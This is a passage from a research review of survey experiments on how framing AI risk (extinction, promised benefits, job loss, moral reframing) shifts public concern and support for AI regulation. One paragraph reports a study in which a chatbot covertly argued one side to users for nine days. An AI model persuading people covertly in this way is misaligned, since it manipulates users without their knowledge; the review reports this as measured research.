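|---|---|---|---|
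| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact (1–10) | Second | -0.42 | No, but narrowly |
| Their impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of these estimates points toward distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's results for likelihood and impact are consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but not with a much larger one.

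*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that talk of long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Her version is closer to what the experiments can support. They show that reading a few headlines doesn't make individuals noticeably less concerned about present harms in the next few minutes. But the critics also worry about newspapers, legislatures and research funders, where a front page or committee hearing given to one subject can't be given to another. The experiments may also have missed some distraction among individuals, because everyone answered questions about present harms and was thereby reminded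 of them. Asking people to rank the risks would have been a tougher test. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in the first two experiments, but their article reports only the separate ratings.

### Whether fear becomes support for rules

In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people would support a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one. In the second, they also asked about support for AI governance. The published article reports no effects for any of these questions. It is therefore evidence that doom framing raises concern, but it doesn't show whether that concern turns into support for safety rules.

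In their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for policies that put safety before innovation. This is only a correlation, like the link in their poll question, so it can't show that making people more worried would make them more supportive of such policies.

A master's student at the University of Oxford ran a randomized experiment with 1,200 Americans to test how the framing of AI risk affects support for AI policies. Three groups read articles explaining how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was meant to frighten, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. All three groups were more supportive than the control group of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration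 regulates medicines. The differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

The student warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so the details deserve little weight. One still worth following up is that the hopeful article seems to have had as much effect as the frightening one partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work.

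Fear on its own might lower people's confidence that testing can make AI safe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change views, the researchers also gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and 97 people in that group passed a reading test. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The data on testing were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, and readers didn't hold developers any more responsible for harms than before.

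This finding should worry advocates of mandatory testing, because a message that AI may kill everyone could also persuade people that tests are useless. Readers might then want a ban, or give up on the subject. But the finding is fragile, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the second set may have drawn gloomier answers. They also didn't ask about regulation. Campaigns provide some practical evidence of the same problem. Extinction messages tend to rank low in message tests and, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), have not produced sustained mobilization.

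### Promises of a better life

A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication* tested a mild, secular version of salvation framing and included direct questions about regulation. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans matched to the census on age, education, race and other characteristics. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All," which described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalized teaching. Others read an article of similar length that covered the same subjects but stressed harms, such as students never learning to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

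The article about benefits made readers more optimistic about AI's effects and more supportive of developing it, but it did not reduce the importance they gave to federal regulation. The article about harms increased that importance by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. These results suggest that talking about benefits such as cures is unlikely to weaken public support for safety rules.

The effect of the harms article may be somewhat overstated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers were probably more attentive than the controls, and attentive people may care more about regulation anyway. The harms article also isn't a good example of doom framing, because it dealt mostly with everyday problems such as errors and surveillance.

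Brodeur and colleagues tested a narrower promise in their experiment on AI and the environment. Their positive texts described AI saving energy in buildings, and their negative ones described the electricity and emissions that AI requires. They write in the abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the estimated drop was 4.2 points on a scale from -100 to 100, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard, even on the more lenient one-sided test. Average support in the control group was about 42, so even if the drop is real, people who read the positive texts still clearly favored regulation.

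The version attributed to a journalist produced a significant fall of 6 points, while the version attributed to a scientist didn't produce a significant fall. This difference in significance doesn't show that the two versions had different effects, and Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger had little effect on attitudes.

| Message | Scale | Change in belief that AI's effects are good | Change in support for regulation |
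|---|---|---|---|
| Harms (*Science Communication*, 2025) | 1 to 7 | -0.80 | +0.21 |
| Benefits (*Science Communication*, 2025) | 1 to 7 | +0.40 | No significant change |
| Environmental harms (Brodeur and colleagues) | -100 to 100 | -29.4 | +5.4 |
| Environmental benefits (Brodeur and colleagues) | -100 to 100 | +20.5 | -4.2, not significant |

In both experiments, bad news changed beliefs about AI roughly four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. One likely reason is that most people favored regulation before they read anything, so there were fewer people left to persuade. Another is that support for regulation also depends on opinions about government, which an article on AI doesn't address. The effect was much larger when the policy closely matched the message. Brodeur and colleagues' positive texts raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling systems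 by 15 points, more than three times their effect on support for regulation.

Neither experiment fully tests salvation framing. Brodeur and colleagues asked about environmental regulation, which provides little evidence about support for model testing or liability, and efficient air conditioning is a much smaller benefit than deliverance from disease or death. Neither promise included the claim that rules would delay the benefits. Andreessen's case against regulation depends on that claim, and it might well lower support for safety rules more than good news alone does.

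### An audience that came to hear about superintelligence

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Attendees could answer the same short survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that, among the 89 people whose responses they could match, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and the rest didn't change theirs.

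Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upward as if they were equally likely to move either way. That makes chance a poor explanation for the rise, but it doesn't identify the cause. Attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to be worried, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Others may have reconsidered just because they saw the question a second time. Comparing attendees with a control group that faced some of the same pressures but didn't hear the argument would have shown what the argument added.

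The 89 people were also unusual in that they chose to attend a talk about extinction. Before it began, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was around 50 percent. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, the median was 5 percent. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the matched results would exaggerate the effect.

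The most interesting pattern in the survey has a similar problem. Among the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the topic before, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. Newcomers would plausibly learn more from an introductory talk, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and someone who has just been startled by an argument may remember having known less about it than they did.

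A lottery would have solved most of these problems. If the organizers had offered seats at random to half the people who wanted to attend and surveyed everyone that evening, they could have compared people equally interested in the subject. The result still wouldn't have applied to the general public, and the survey would have measured alarm instead of support for a law. Kestin and Soares did ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 93 percent agreed before the talk and 96 percent after it, so agreement had little room to rise.

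Other studies have the same weakness. *Paper Summary* describes research on American and Dutch attitudes to extinction risk in which everyone received the same message between two rounds of questions. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI, and concern rose after every story. It rose more when the story had an identifiable victim than when it gave statistics. This comparison is more useful than the overall rise because readers of both kinds of story answered the questions twice.

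### Missing party comparisons

These experiments don't show whether doom or salvation framing affects Democrats and Republicans differently. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but their article doesn't report effects by party or ideology. The *Science Communication* article doesn't either, though it lists differences among demographic groups and messages attributed to a political party as topics for future research. Brodeur and colleagues don't divide their main results by party. Kestin and Soares didn't ask attendees which party they supported.

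The samples were probably too small to detect differences between parties unless those differences were large. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the effect of the harms article on support for regulation had a standard error of about 0.08 points. If the sample were evenly split between two parties, a difference in the effect between them would have to be about 0.44 points, twice the average effect, to be detected reliably. The third of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had more people, but the difference would still have had to be about as large as the whole effect of the headlines on fear of catastrophe. The lack of reported party differences is therefore not evidence that the parties responded similarly.

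Older results may also not hold today. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) summarizes national surveys from the late 2010s in which Democrats and less religious people viewed AI more positively than Republicans and religious people did. By 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say their opinion of AI had improved. Since people in each party held different views of AI when a message was tested in 2020, even a party difference measured then might not apply now.

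### When opposing messages meet

Most of these experiments gave each person only one side of the argument. In a real campaign, someone who hears that AI may end humanity will also hear that it will cure cancer. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied the effect of competing arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first asked people to rate the strength of arguments about limiting urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally, then gave other people different combinations of the strong and weak ones.

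Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving people near where they would have been if they had heard neither. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated. Sometimes a weak argument backfired when people heard it alongside a strong opposing one. For AI, this means that a large effect in a one-sided experiment may disappear once opponents reply, and that a campaign gains little by repeating a warning its audience finds far-fetched.

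In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of these framings for AI, with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Some read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems," some that it "could spell the end of humanity," some read both, and some read neither. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 (most supportive) by averaging answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

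| Message | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Promise only | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Doom only | 2.41 |

Average support was in the order expected if competing messages cancel each other out, but the only significant difference was between the group that read the promise message and the group that read the doom message. The group that read both didn't differ significantly from any other. The one-sentence messages had so little effect on their own that there was little to cancel, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts Chong and Druckman.

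The images had no clear effect by themselves but made more difference when combined with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the doom sentence appeared with images of murderous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and highest, at 2.70, when the promise appeared with images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri. This is one reason to suspect that a well-made film or advertisement could have a larger effect than a single sentence in a survey.

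### When time passes

People rarely hear both sides at the same moment. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks, and most people gave more weight to the one they heard last. The effect of the earlier message had faded by the time they heard the later one. But people who thought carefully about a message when they first received it had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier.

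In the AI debate, the usual pattern favors whoever speaks closest to a vote, while the exception favors whoever first gets people to think hard about the issue. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) repeated this kind of experiment on health care but let participants choose what to read between messages. They tended to look for material that agreed with the first message, rather than forget it, and to reject later arguments against it. People can easily choose their news about AI, so a first impression might last longer outside the laboratory than an ordinary survey experiment would suggest.

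None of the experiments on doom or promise described above surveyed participants again weeks later, and Bingaman and colleagues left whether effects last as a question for future research. The nearest recent evidence comes from studies of AI persuading people about other subjects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards but by 1.9 points at a later follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

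*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) followed the decline in more detail. The researchers assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of a chatbot. For nine days in July 2026, one version argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, while the other gave a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations during those nine days, by 0.10 about three weeks later and by 0.03 after nine weeks, when the difference was no longer significant. The effect on one belief faded more slowly. Weeks after the conversations, people who had used the one-sided version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. If attitudes toward AI follow the same pattern, people might still believe a claim about what experts think after the alarm that came with it has faded.

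*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), which Coppock wrote with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, tested five opinion articles on various policies and found effects that were still present a month later. It also found that Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Unlike five headlines about catastrophe, an op-ed makes a sustained case for a particular policy.

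A good follow-up study on AI would be expensive because it would need a very large sample. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 3-point effect on a yes-or-no question takes about 8,700 people. If two-thirds of the effect faded within a month, researchers would need about 78,000 people, nine times as many, to detect what remained. Comparing the lasting effect between parties would require even more.

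## Experiments on job loss

Most people already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the autumn of 2024, 66 percent of a control group of 3,304 Americans, Germans and Italians told Battiston and colleagues that they expected AI to reduce employment. In 2026, 73 percent of about 2,500 working-class American voters were worried about job losses from AI, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Messages about jobs also rank near the top in campaigners' tests. It is therefore puzzling that when researchers tell people more about the threat, they tend to worry more but often don't change their views on policy.

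### Warnings about everyone's jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in either 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but had no detectable effect on support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

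Of three forecasts of upheaval from AI, only the one with the latest date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found it more credible than a forecast of upheaval within two years. That is plausible, but they didn't test credibility. The three dates may also have had much the same effect, with only one reaching statistical significance by chance. If credibility was the reason, the same forecasts might have different effects now that people have seen two more years of progress in AI.

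The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on policy views. If the four groups were equal in size, comparing all the forecast readers with the control group could reliably detect only a change of about 6.5 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. Battiston and colleagues found an effect of about that size with a sample nearly five times as large.

Some respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. An optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and a balanced version combined the two. In the control group, 64 percent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Because the pessimistic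 statement paired its warning with a promise, some readers may have been endorsing the promise. The forecasts that Menon and Zhang used, by contrast, only described what experts expected.

Respondents wanted politicians to act, but this did not translate into support for any particular action. When they chose from a list of nine policies, support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Perhaps hearing any politician discuss AI makes people want more policies of every kind. Support for taxing companies that use robots was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The fall in petition support that Battiston and colleagues report came from the optimistic and balanced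 statements, which each lowered it by about 3 points.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences in policy views. But a sample that size could reliably detect a difference between readers of the pessimistic statement and the control group only if it was about 7 points or more, slightly larger than the original effect. The follow-up therefore doesn't show whether the effect disappeared or only shrank by half.

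### Risk to one's own job

People who hear that AI threatens jobs may assume that it threatens someone else's. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) instead asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers how likely they themselves were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. About half the respondents then saw their own answer next to the average estimate that people in their occupation had given in a 2020 survey. That average suggested a higher risk than some respondents had guessed and a lower risk than others had.

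Workers who received bad news wanted higher taxes, a larger basic income and more government-funded retraining. They also became more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. Learning that the risk was 50 to 100 points higher than they had thought raised their preferred tax rate by 4 points and slightly more than doubled their preferred basic income. Surprises that large were probably rare, because average estimates for broad occupations in Golin and Rauh's survey ranged from under a quarter to nearly a half. Bad news also made people less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election, which would be a serious drawback for a campaign.

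In the control group, people with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain they would lose their jobs wanted a rate of about 33 percent. The much smaller effect in the experiment suggests that much of this gap has causes other than fear of job loss. Using a poll that links this fear to support for redistribution could therefore lead to greatly overestimating the effect of a message about job loss.

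In an experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues describe, workers watched videos of language models performing the most common core task in their own occupation. The videos raised support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This result may differ from Golin and Rauh's because the videos drew attention to the technology, whereas Golin and Rauh's percentage drew attention to the worker's own prospects. But in earlier studies by Zhang, neither general nor job-specific information about automation changed people's policy preferences, even though it changed their beliefs about the risk.

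Reassurance can also change beliefs without changing policy views. In early 2019, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany (*The End of Work Feels Near*, 2022). Some read about research that found robots caused no net job loss. Their concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations and had not rebounded in a follow-up survey. The fall was mainly among people who were pessimistic about technology, but their policy views didn't change. Only people who were already optimistic became less supportive of government intervention.

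The people who most needed reassurance were partly reassured but still wanted the same policies. This is one reason to doubt that companies could reduce demands for intervention just by showing that fears of job loss are exaggerated. However, Arntz and colleagues collected their data almost four years before ChatGPT appeared, and evidence about robots may be less reassuring to people who work with words.

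### Fairness and blame

Many Americans don't seem to blame companies for automating, although unions and politicians who use labor framing often present job losses as something companies do to workers. For *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), Ladreit gave 2,977 Americans a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20 percent of its workers. The control group's article gave no reason for the layoffs, while in the other versions the company was replacing workers with machines.

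Readers who learned about the machines were no more supportive of retraining, financial help for displaced workers, higher taxes on firms or regulation of how firms operate. They became more likely to think firms are justified in automating. They also worried more about American jobs, but not about their own.

The control group in Ladreit's experiment also read about layoffs, so the experiment tests what automation adds to a story about layoffs. It doesn't show that such stories have no effect. Nearly 75 percent of the control group supported retraining and financial help, so reading about any kind of layoff may have been enough to persuade the people who were open to it.

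Losing jobs to automation seems to anger people less than losing them to foreign competition. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, whose work Ladreit reviews, found that stories about jobs lost to trade strongly increased demand for protection, while stories about jobs lost to automation had relatively small effects. Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that automation and AI did less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers.

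Among Ladreit's respondents who said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition, learning that automation had caused the layoffs removed their extra support for tariffs and immigration limits. This result comes from a small part of the sample, but it suggests that accurately attributing layoffs to automation might weaken the nationalist version of sovereignty framing among displaced workers. A message that stressed unfairness might have a larger effect. Golin and Rauh cite a survey experiment in which Karen Jeffrey raised support for redistribution by discussing automation in a way that heightened concerns about fairness.

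### Compensation, limits on automation and safety rules

Compensation, such as unemployment benefits, basic income or retraining, helps people who lose work. Limits on automation, such as robot taxes, are meant to prevent some of the losses. Safety rules may not save any jobs. A labor message could raise support for one of these policies while lowering support for another.

For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023 and gave them three work tasks, including improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those who used it became less supportive of government limits on AI and less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to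 the left.

Users were no more worried about losing their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to gain from AI but thought other people would suffer through no fault of their own. This explanation needs to be tested separately, because the researchers had registered a prediction that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology. If the explanation is right, growing use of AI at work could make it easier to argue for benefits but harder to argue for limits on AI.

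| Experiment | What people saw or did | Support for compensation | Support for limits on technology or firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Expert forecast of widespread job loss | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Battiston and colleagues | Politician's warning about jobs | Slight rise | Slight rise |
| Golin and Rauh | Estimated risk in own occupation | Rise after bad news | Not a main outcome |
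| Anelli and colleagues | AI doing own main task | No rise | Rise |
| Ladreit | Layoffs due to machines, compared with unexplained layoffs | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Used ChatGPT for work tasks | Rise | Fall |

Aina Gallego and colleagues, whose study Haslberger and colleagues describe, found the same pattern as Anelli. Information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. So labor framing can build demand for limits as well as benefits, especially when people see what the technology can do to their own work. That pattern could still be a coincidence, because there are so few experiments and they differ in country, year and wording.

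There is much less evidence on safety rules. The policies in these experiments mostly concern how employers use technology, or "AI regulation" in general. A worker who supports regulation after watching AI do her job may be picturing a law against replacing her. She could reasonably lose interest if she learned that the bill requires companies to check whether a model can help build a bioweapon.

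*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) tested how news about jobs affects support for regulating AI. Some respondents read about threats to routine work and others about threats to white-collar work. The news had only modest effects on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Such messages might therefore have limited reach, because only 24 percent of the control group in Battiston and colleagues' study knew that language models work by prediction.

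Messages about the dignity of work may reduce support for compensating people who lose their jobs. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a poll in which most people wanted the dignity and sense of purpose of a paid job even if they didn't need one for a sustainable income. For them, a benefit check would replace only the lost income, so preventing the job loss would make more sense. This prediction is reasonable, but none of the messages in the table separated losing income from losing dignity.

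### Differences by class and party

Fear of losing work to AI extends to high earners. Golin and Rauh found more of this fear among younger and less educated people, but workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners put their own risk at nearly 50 percent. In a June 2026 Ipsos poll, two-thirds of American workers expected AI to make the experience of work worse. According to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), most use of AI tools was by college graduates and people with six-figure incomes. If using AI makes people less supportive of limits on it, as it did in Britain, these professionals could become harder to recruit into a coalition for AI rules, even while they support more generous benefits.

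So far, the places and workers most exposed to AI haven't reacted as though they were losing from it. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, 2025) studied American counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. A standard-deviation increase in their measure of local demand for AI workers raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 points. They attribute this to moderates rewarding the party in power for a good local economy and to educated workers moving in. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* links exposure to AI in Western Europe with support for the mainstream right. Large layoffs could change both patterns.

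Antoniades and colleagues also doubt that experiments in which people imagine losing their jobs can predict how they will vote. They point out that Andrew Yang centered his 2020 presidential campaign on technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. His failure isn't strong evidence that the subject can't win votes, since he was only one candidate and ran before ChatGPT existed. But it is a reminder that voters can ignore automation, while respondents in an experiment have to think about it for a few minutes.

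The experiments provide little evidence that job messages affect left and right differently. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects of their statements did not differ significantly by political ideology. But even with their large sample, they could not reliably detect a left-right difference smaller than about 7 points in the effect of the pessimistic statement on demand for intervention, which is as large as the average effect. Ladreit describes an experiment by Nicole Wu that did show a coalition shift, though on trade and immigration rather than AI rules. A message about automation had no average effect on views of those two issues but had different effects by party.

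The two sides start with different levels of concern about job loss. In the 2019 survey by Arntz and colleagues, left-wing Americans were 0.2 standard deviations more concerned than right-wing Americans about automation raising unemployment, and 0.5 more concerned about its unequal effects. The researchers found no comparable political divide in Germany. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026) reported that Democrats were the most worried about AI's effects on employment, although many Trump voters in Politico's poll also expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

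### What parties say about AI and work

Parties could suggest to voters which policies should follow from job losses, but they have said little about the subject. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work and to classify what each speaker said. The model's judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched the lead human coder's 97.8 percent of the time. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and work made up less than 1 percent of the total.

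Politicians who did discuss AI and work rarely proposed compensation. Enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2 percent of the policy responses in their speeches, followed by regulation and restriction (21.8 percent), training (20.6 percent) and compensation (2.3 percent). Chueri and Törnberg think this is because AI hasn't yet created a large, stable group of people who have lost out. Parties are arguing over how fast to adopt the technology before they know who will need help.

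Only radical-left parties both saw AI mainly as a threat to work and mainly proposed regulating it. About nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view described a threat. Greens also leaned toward seeing a threat but were evenly split between regulation and investment. Social democrats, who have historically represented organized labor, described threats and opportunities about equally and proposed investment more often than regulation.

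Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of the speeches in which they took a clear view of it. This is surprising for the radical right, because earlier research found that workers threatened by automation were more likely to vote for it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national competition and the risk of falling behind are more natural subjects for these parties than workplace rights. If so, sovereignty framing has displaced labor framing among the politicians best placed to bring threatened workers on the right into a coalition for AI rules.

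That may not last. Individual politicians can depart from their party's usual position, as Senator Hawley has by combining anger at technology companies with concern for workers. Parties in government were more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for country and party family. A radical-right party that lost power, or faced visible layoffs among its voters, would have more reason to talk about threats from AI.

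Speeches in favor of regulation were rarely about the dangers that safety rules address. An exploratory analysis found that 36.1 percent of regulatory content was about copyright, the media and creative work, 27.2 percent was about protecting workers from displacement, and 23.7 percent was about regulation compatible with innovation. The remaining 13 percent covered human oversight, platform work and software that manages employees. The researchers selected speeches about work, so these figures don't mean that parliaments ignore catastrophic risk.

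### After the 2026 layoffs

Technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American layoffs in the first half of 2026 while increasing their spending on AI. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* connects these layoffs to a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, in which 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund, as Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. The layoffs may have increased support for this idea, but a single poll can't show whether support rose or why.

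Fewer people chose sharing AI's profits when they could also choose other policies. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 adults which AI policies they would ask policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports that 39.9 percent chose taxing AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend, 37.3 percent chose free retraining and 36.3 percent chose easier access to unemployment benefits. Only 17.7 percent wanted to ban the use of AI. Respondents gave compensation much more prominence than parliaments have.

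An experiment from the same month could show whether messages about job loss build demand for compensation, for rules on AI, or for both. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) describes a plan to show 1,500 Americans one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video covers an unrelated idea in economics. The researchers planned to measure support for general redistribution separately from support for AI regulation. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would also see a phrase asking them to think about advances in AI before answering. This would help separate the effect of learning something from the effect of a reminder.

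Bottan and Preuss have posted no results. With about 500 people per video, their experiment can reliably detect effects of at least about 0.18 standard deviations, or 9 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. That is larger than the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement. If the sample were split evenly between two parties, a video's effect would have to differ by about 18 percentage points between them for the experiment to reliably detect the difference.

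## Experiments that change the moral language

Messages about layoffs and messages about extinction usually appeal to the same two moral values, care and fairness. Campaigners who want more support for safety rules from conservatives could appeal instead to loyalty, authority or purity, a technique called moral reframing. It has worked often enough on other issues to become popular advice, but the few experiments on AI and related technologies have had less encouraging results. They also suggest that moral arguments have a downside, whichever values they appeal to.

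### How moral reframing works

The best-known example is Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's 2013 paper, *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*. They found that liberals tended to see the environment as a moral issue and conservatives didn't. They then found that environmental arguments in newspaper opinion articles and public service announcements mostly appealed to care and the prevention of harm. So conservatives might have been rejecting these arguments more than the policy.

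To test this, Feinberg and Willer wrote a new argument for the same policy that appealed to purity. Some participants read an article about the damage people were doing to nature. Others read about how contaminated the environment had become, with pictures of filthy water and a forest full of garbage, and a third group read something unrelated. Only the contamination article made conservatives more favorable to environmental protection. Neither article changed liberals' attitudes, so the contamination article largely closed the gap between the two sides. Advocates rarely find a message that moves only the side that was less supportive to begin with.

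Reframing has worked on liberals too. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) describes an experiment in which liberals supported military spending more after reading that the military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty than after reading a patriotic argument. In another experiment, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when they read that gay Americans are proud and patriotic.

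The technique assumes that people reject a policy because its supporters appeal to the wrong values. That assumption was plausible for the environment, where the parties were far apart. It is less obviously true of AI rules, which most Republicans already support in most polls. A Republican who opposes a testing law may think it would slow American companies down, and an appeal to loyalty wouldn't address that concern.

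### Persuading opponents or hardening supporters

Two experiments from 2014, with 1,127 Americans in total, tested whether moral arguments persuade people who disagree and whether they entrench the views of people who already agree. Participants read short statements about immigration, the environment, economic markets, social programs and education. Each statement appealed to one of the five moral values, and participants had to write arguments supporting it. A control group gave its opinions before seeing any statements. All the statements took conservative positions in the first experiment and liberal positions in the second.

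| Position argued for | Values appealed to | Effect on liberals | Effect on conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Care, fairness or loyalty | No clear change | No clear change |
| Conservative | Authority or purity | No clear change | More conservative |
| Liberal | Care or fairness | More liberal | No clear change |
| Liberal | Loyalty, authority or purity | More liberal | More liberal |

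People became more entrenched in their own side's position in both experiments, but they moved toward the other side's position in only one. Arguments for liberal positions that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity shifted opinion toward those positions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Liberals shifted about as much as conservatives, so these arguments won supporters without clearly narrowing the gap between the two groups. The usual arguments from care and fairness widened the gap because they moved only liberals.

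People who write arguments for a position may persuade themselves of it, and the control group hadn't written any when it gave its opinions. But writing arguments based on care and fairness didn't shift conservatives' opinions, so the writing can't be the whole explanation.

For AI rules, entrenchment may be the more likely result, since a message about loyalty would reach many Republicans who already favor testing. That could still be useful because few voters rank AI among their most important issues, and a campaign might gain more from supporters who care strongly than from a few extra supporters who don't.

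In two later experiments, Voelkel and colleagues had 4,138 people read about a hypothetical Democrat running against Donald Trump in 2020 on a platform of reducing economic inequality. The candidate won significantly more support when he justified the platform with patriotism, family and respect for tradition than when he spoke of equality and social justice. The gains came from conservatives and, unexpectedly, from moderates. Making the platform more or less progressive had only small and inconsistent effects on support.

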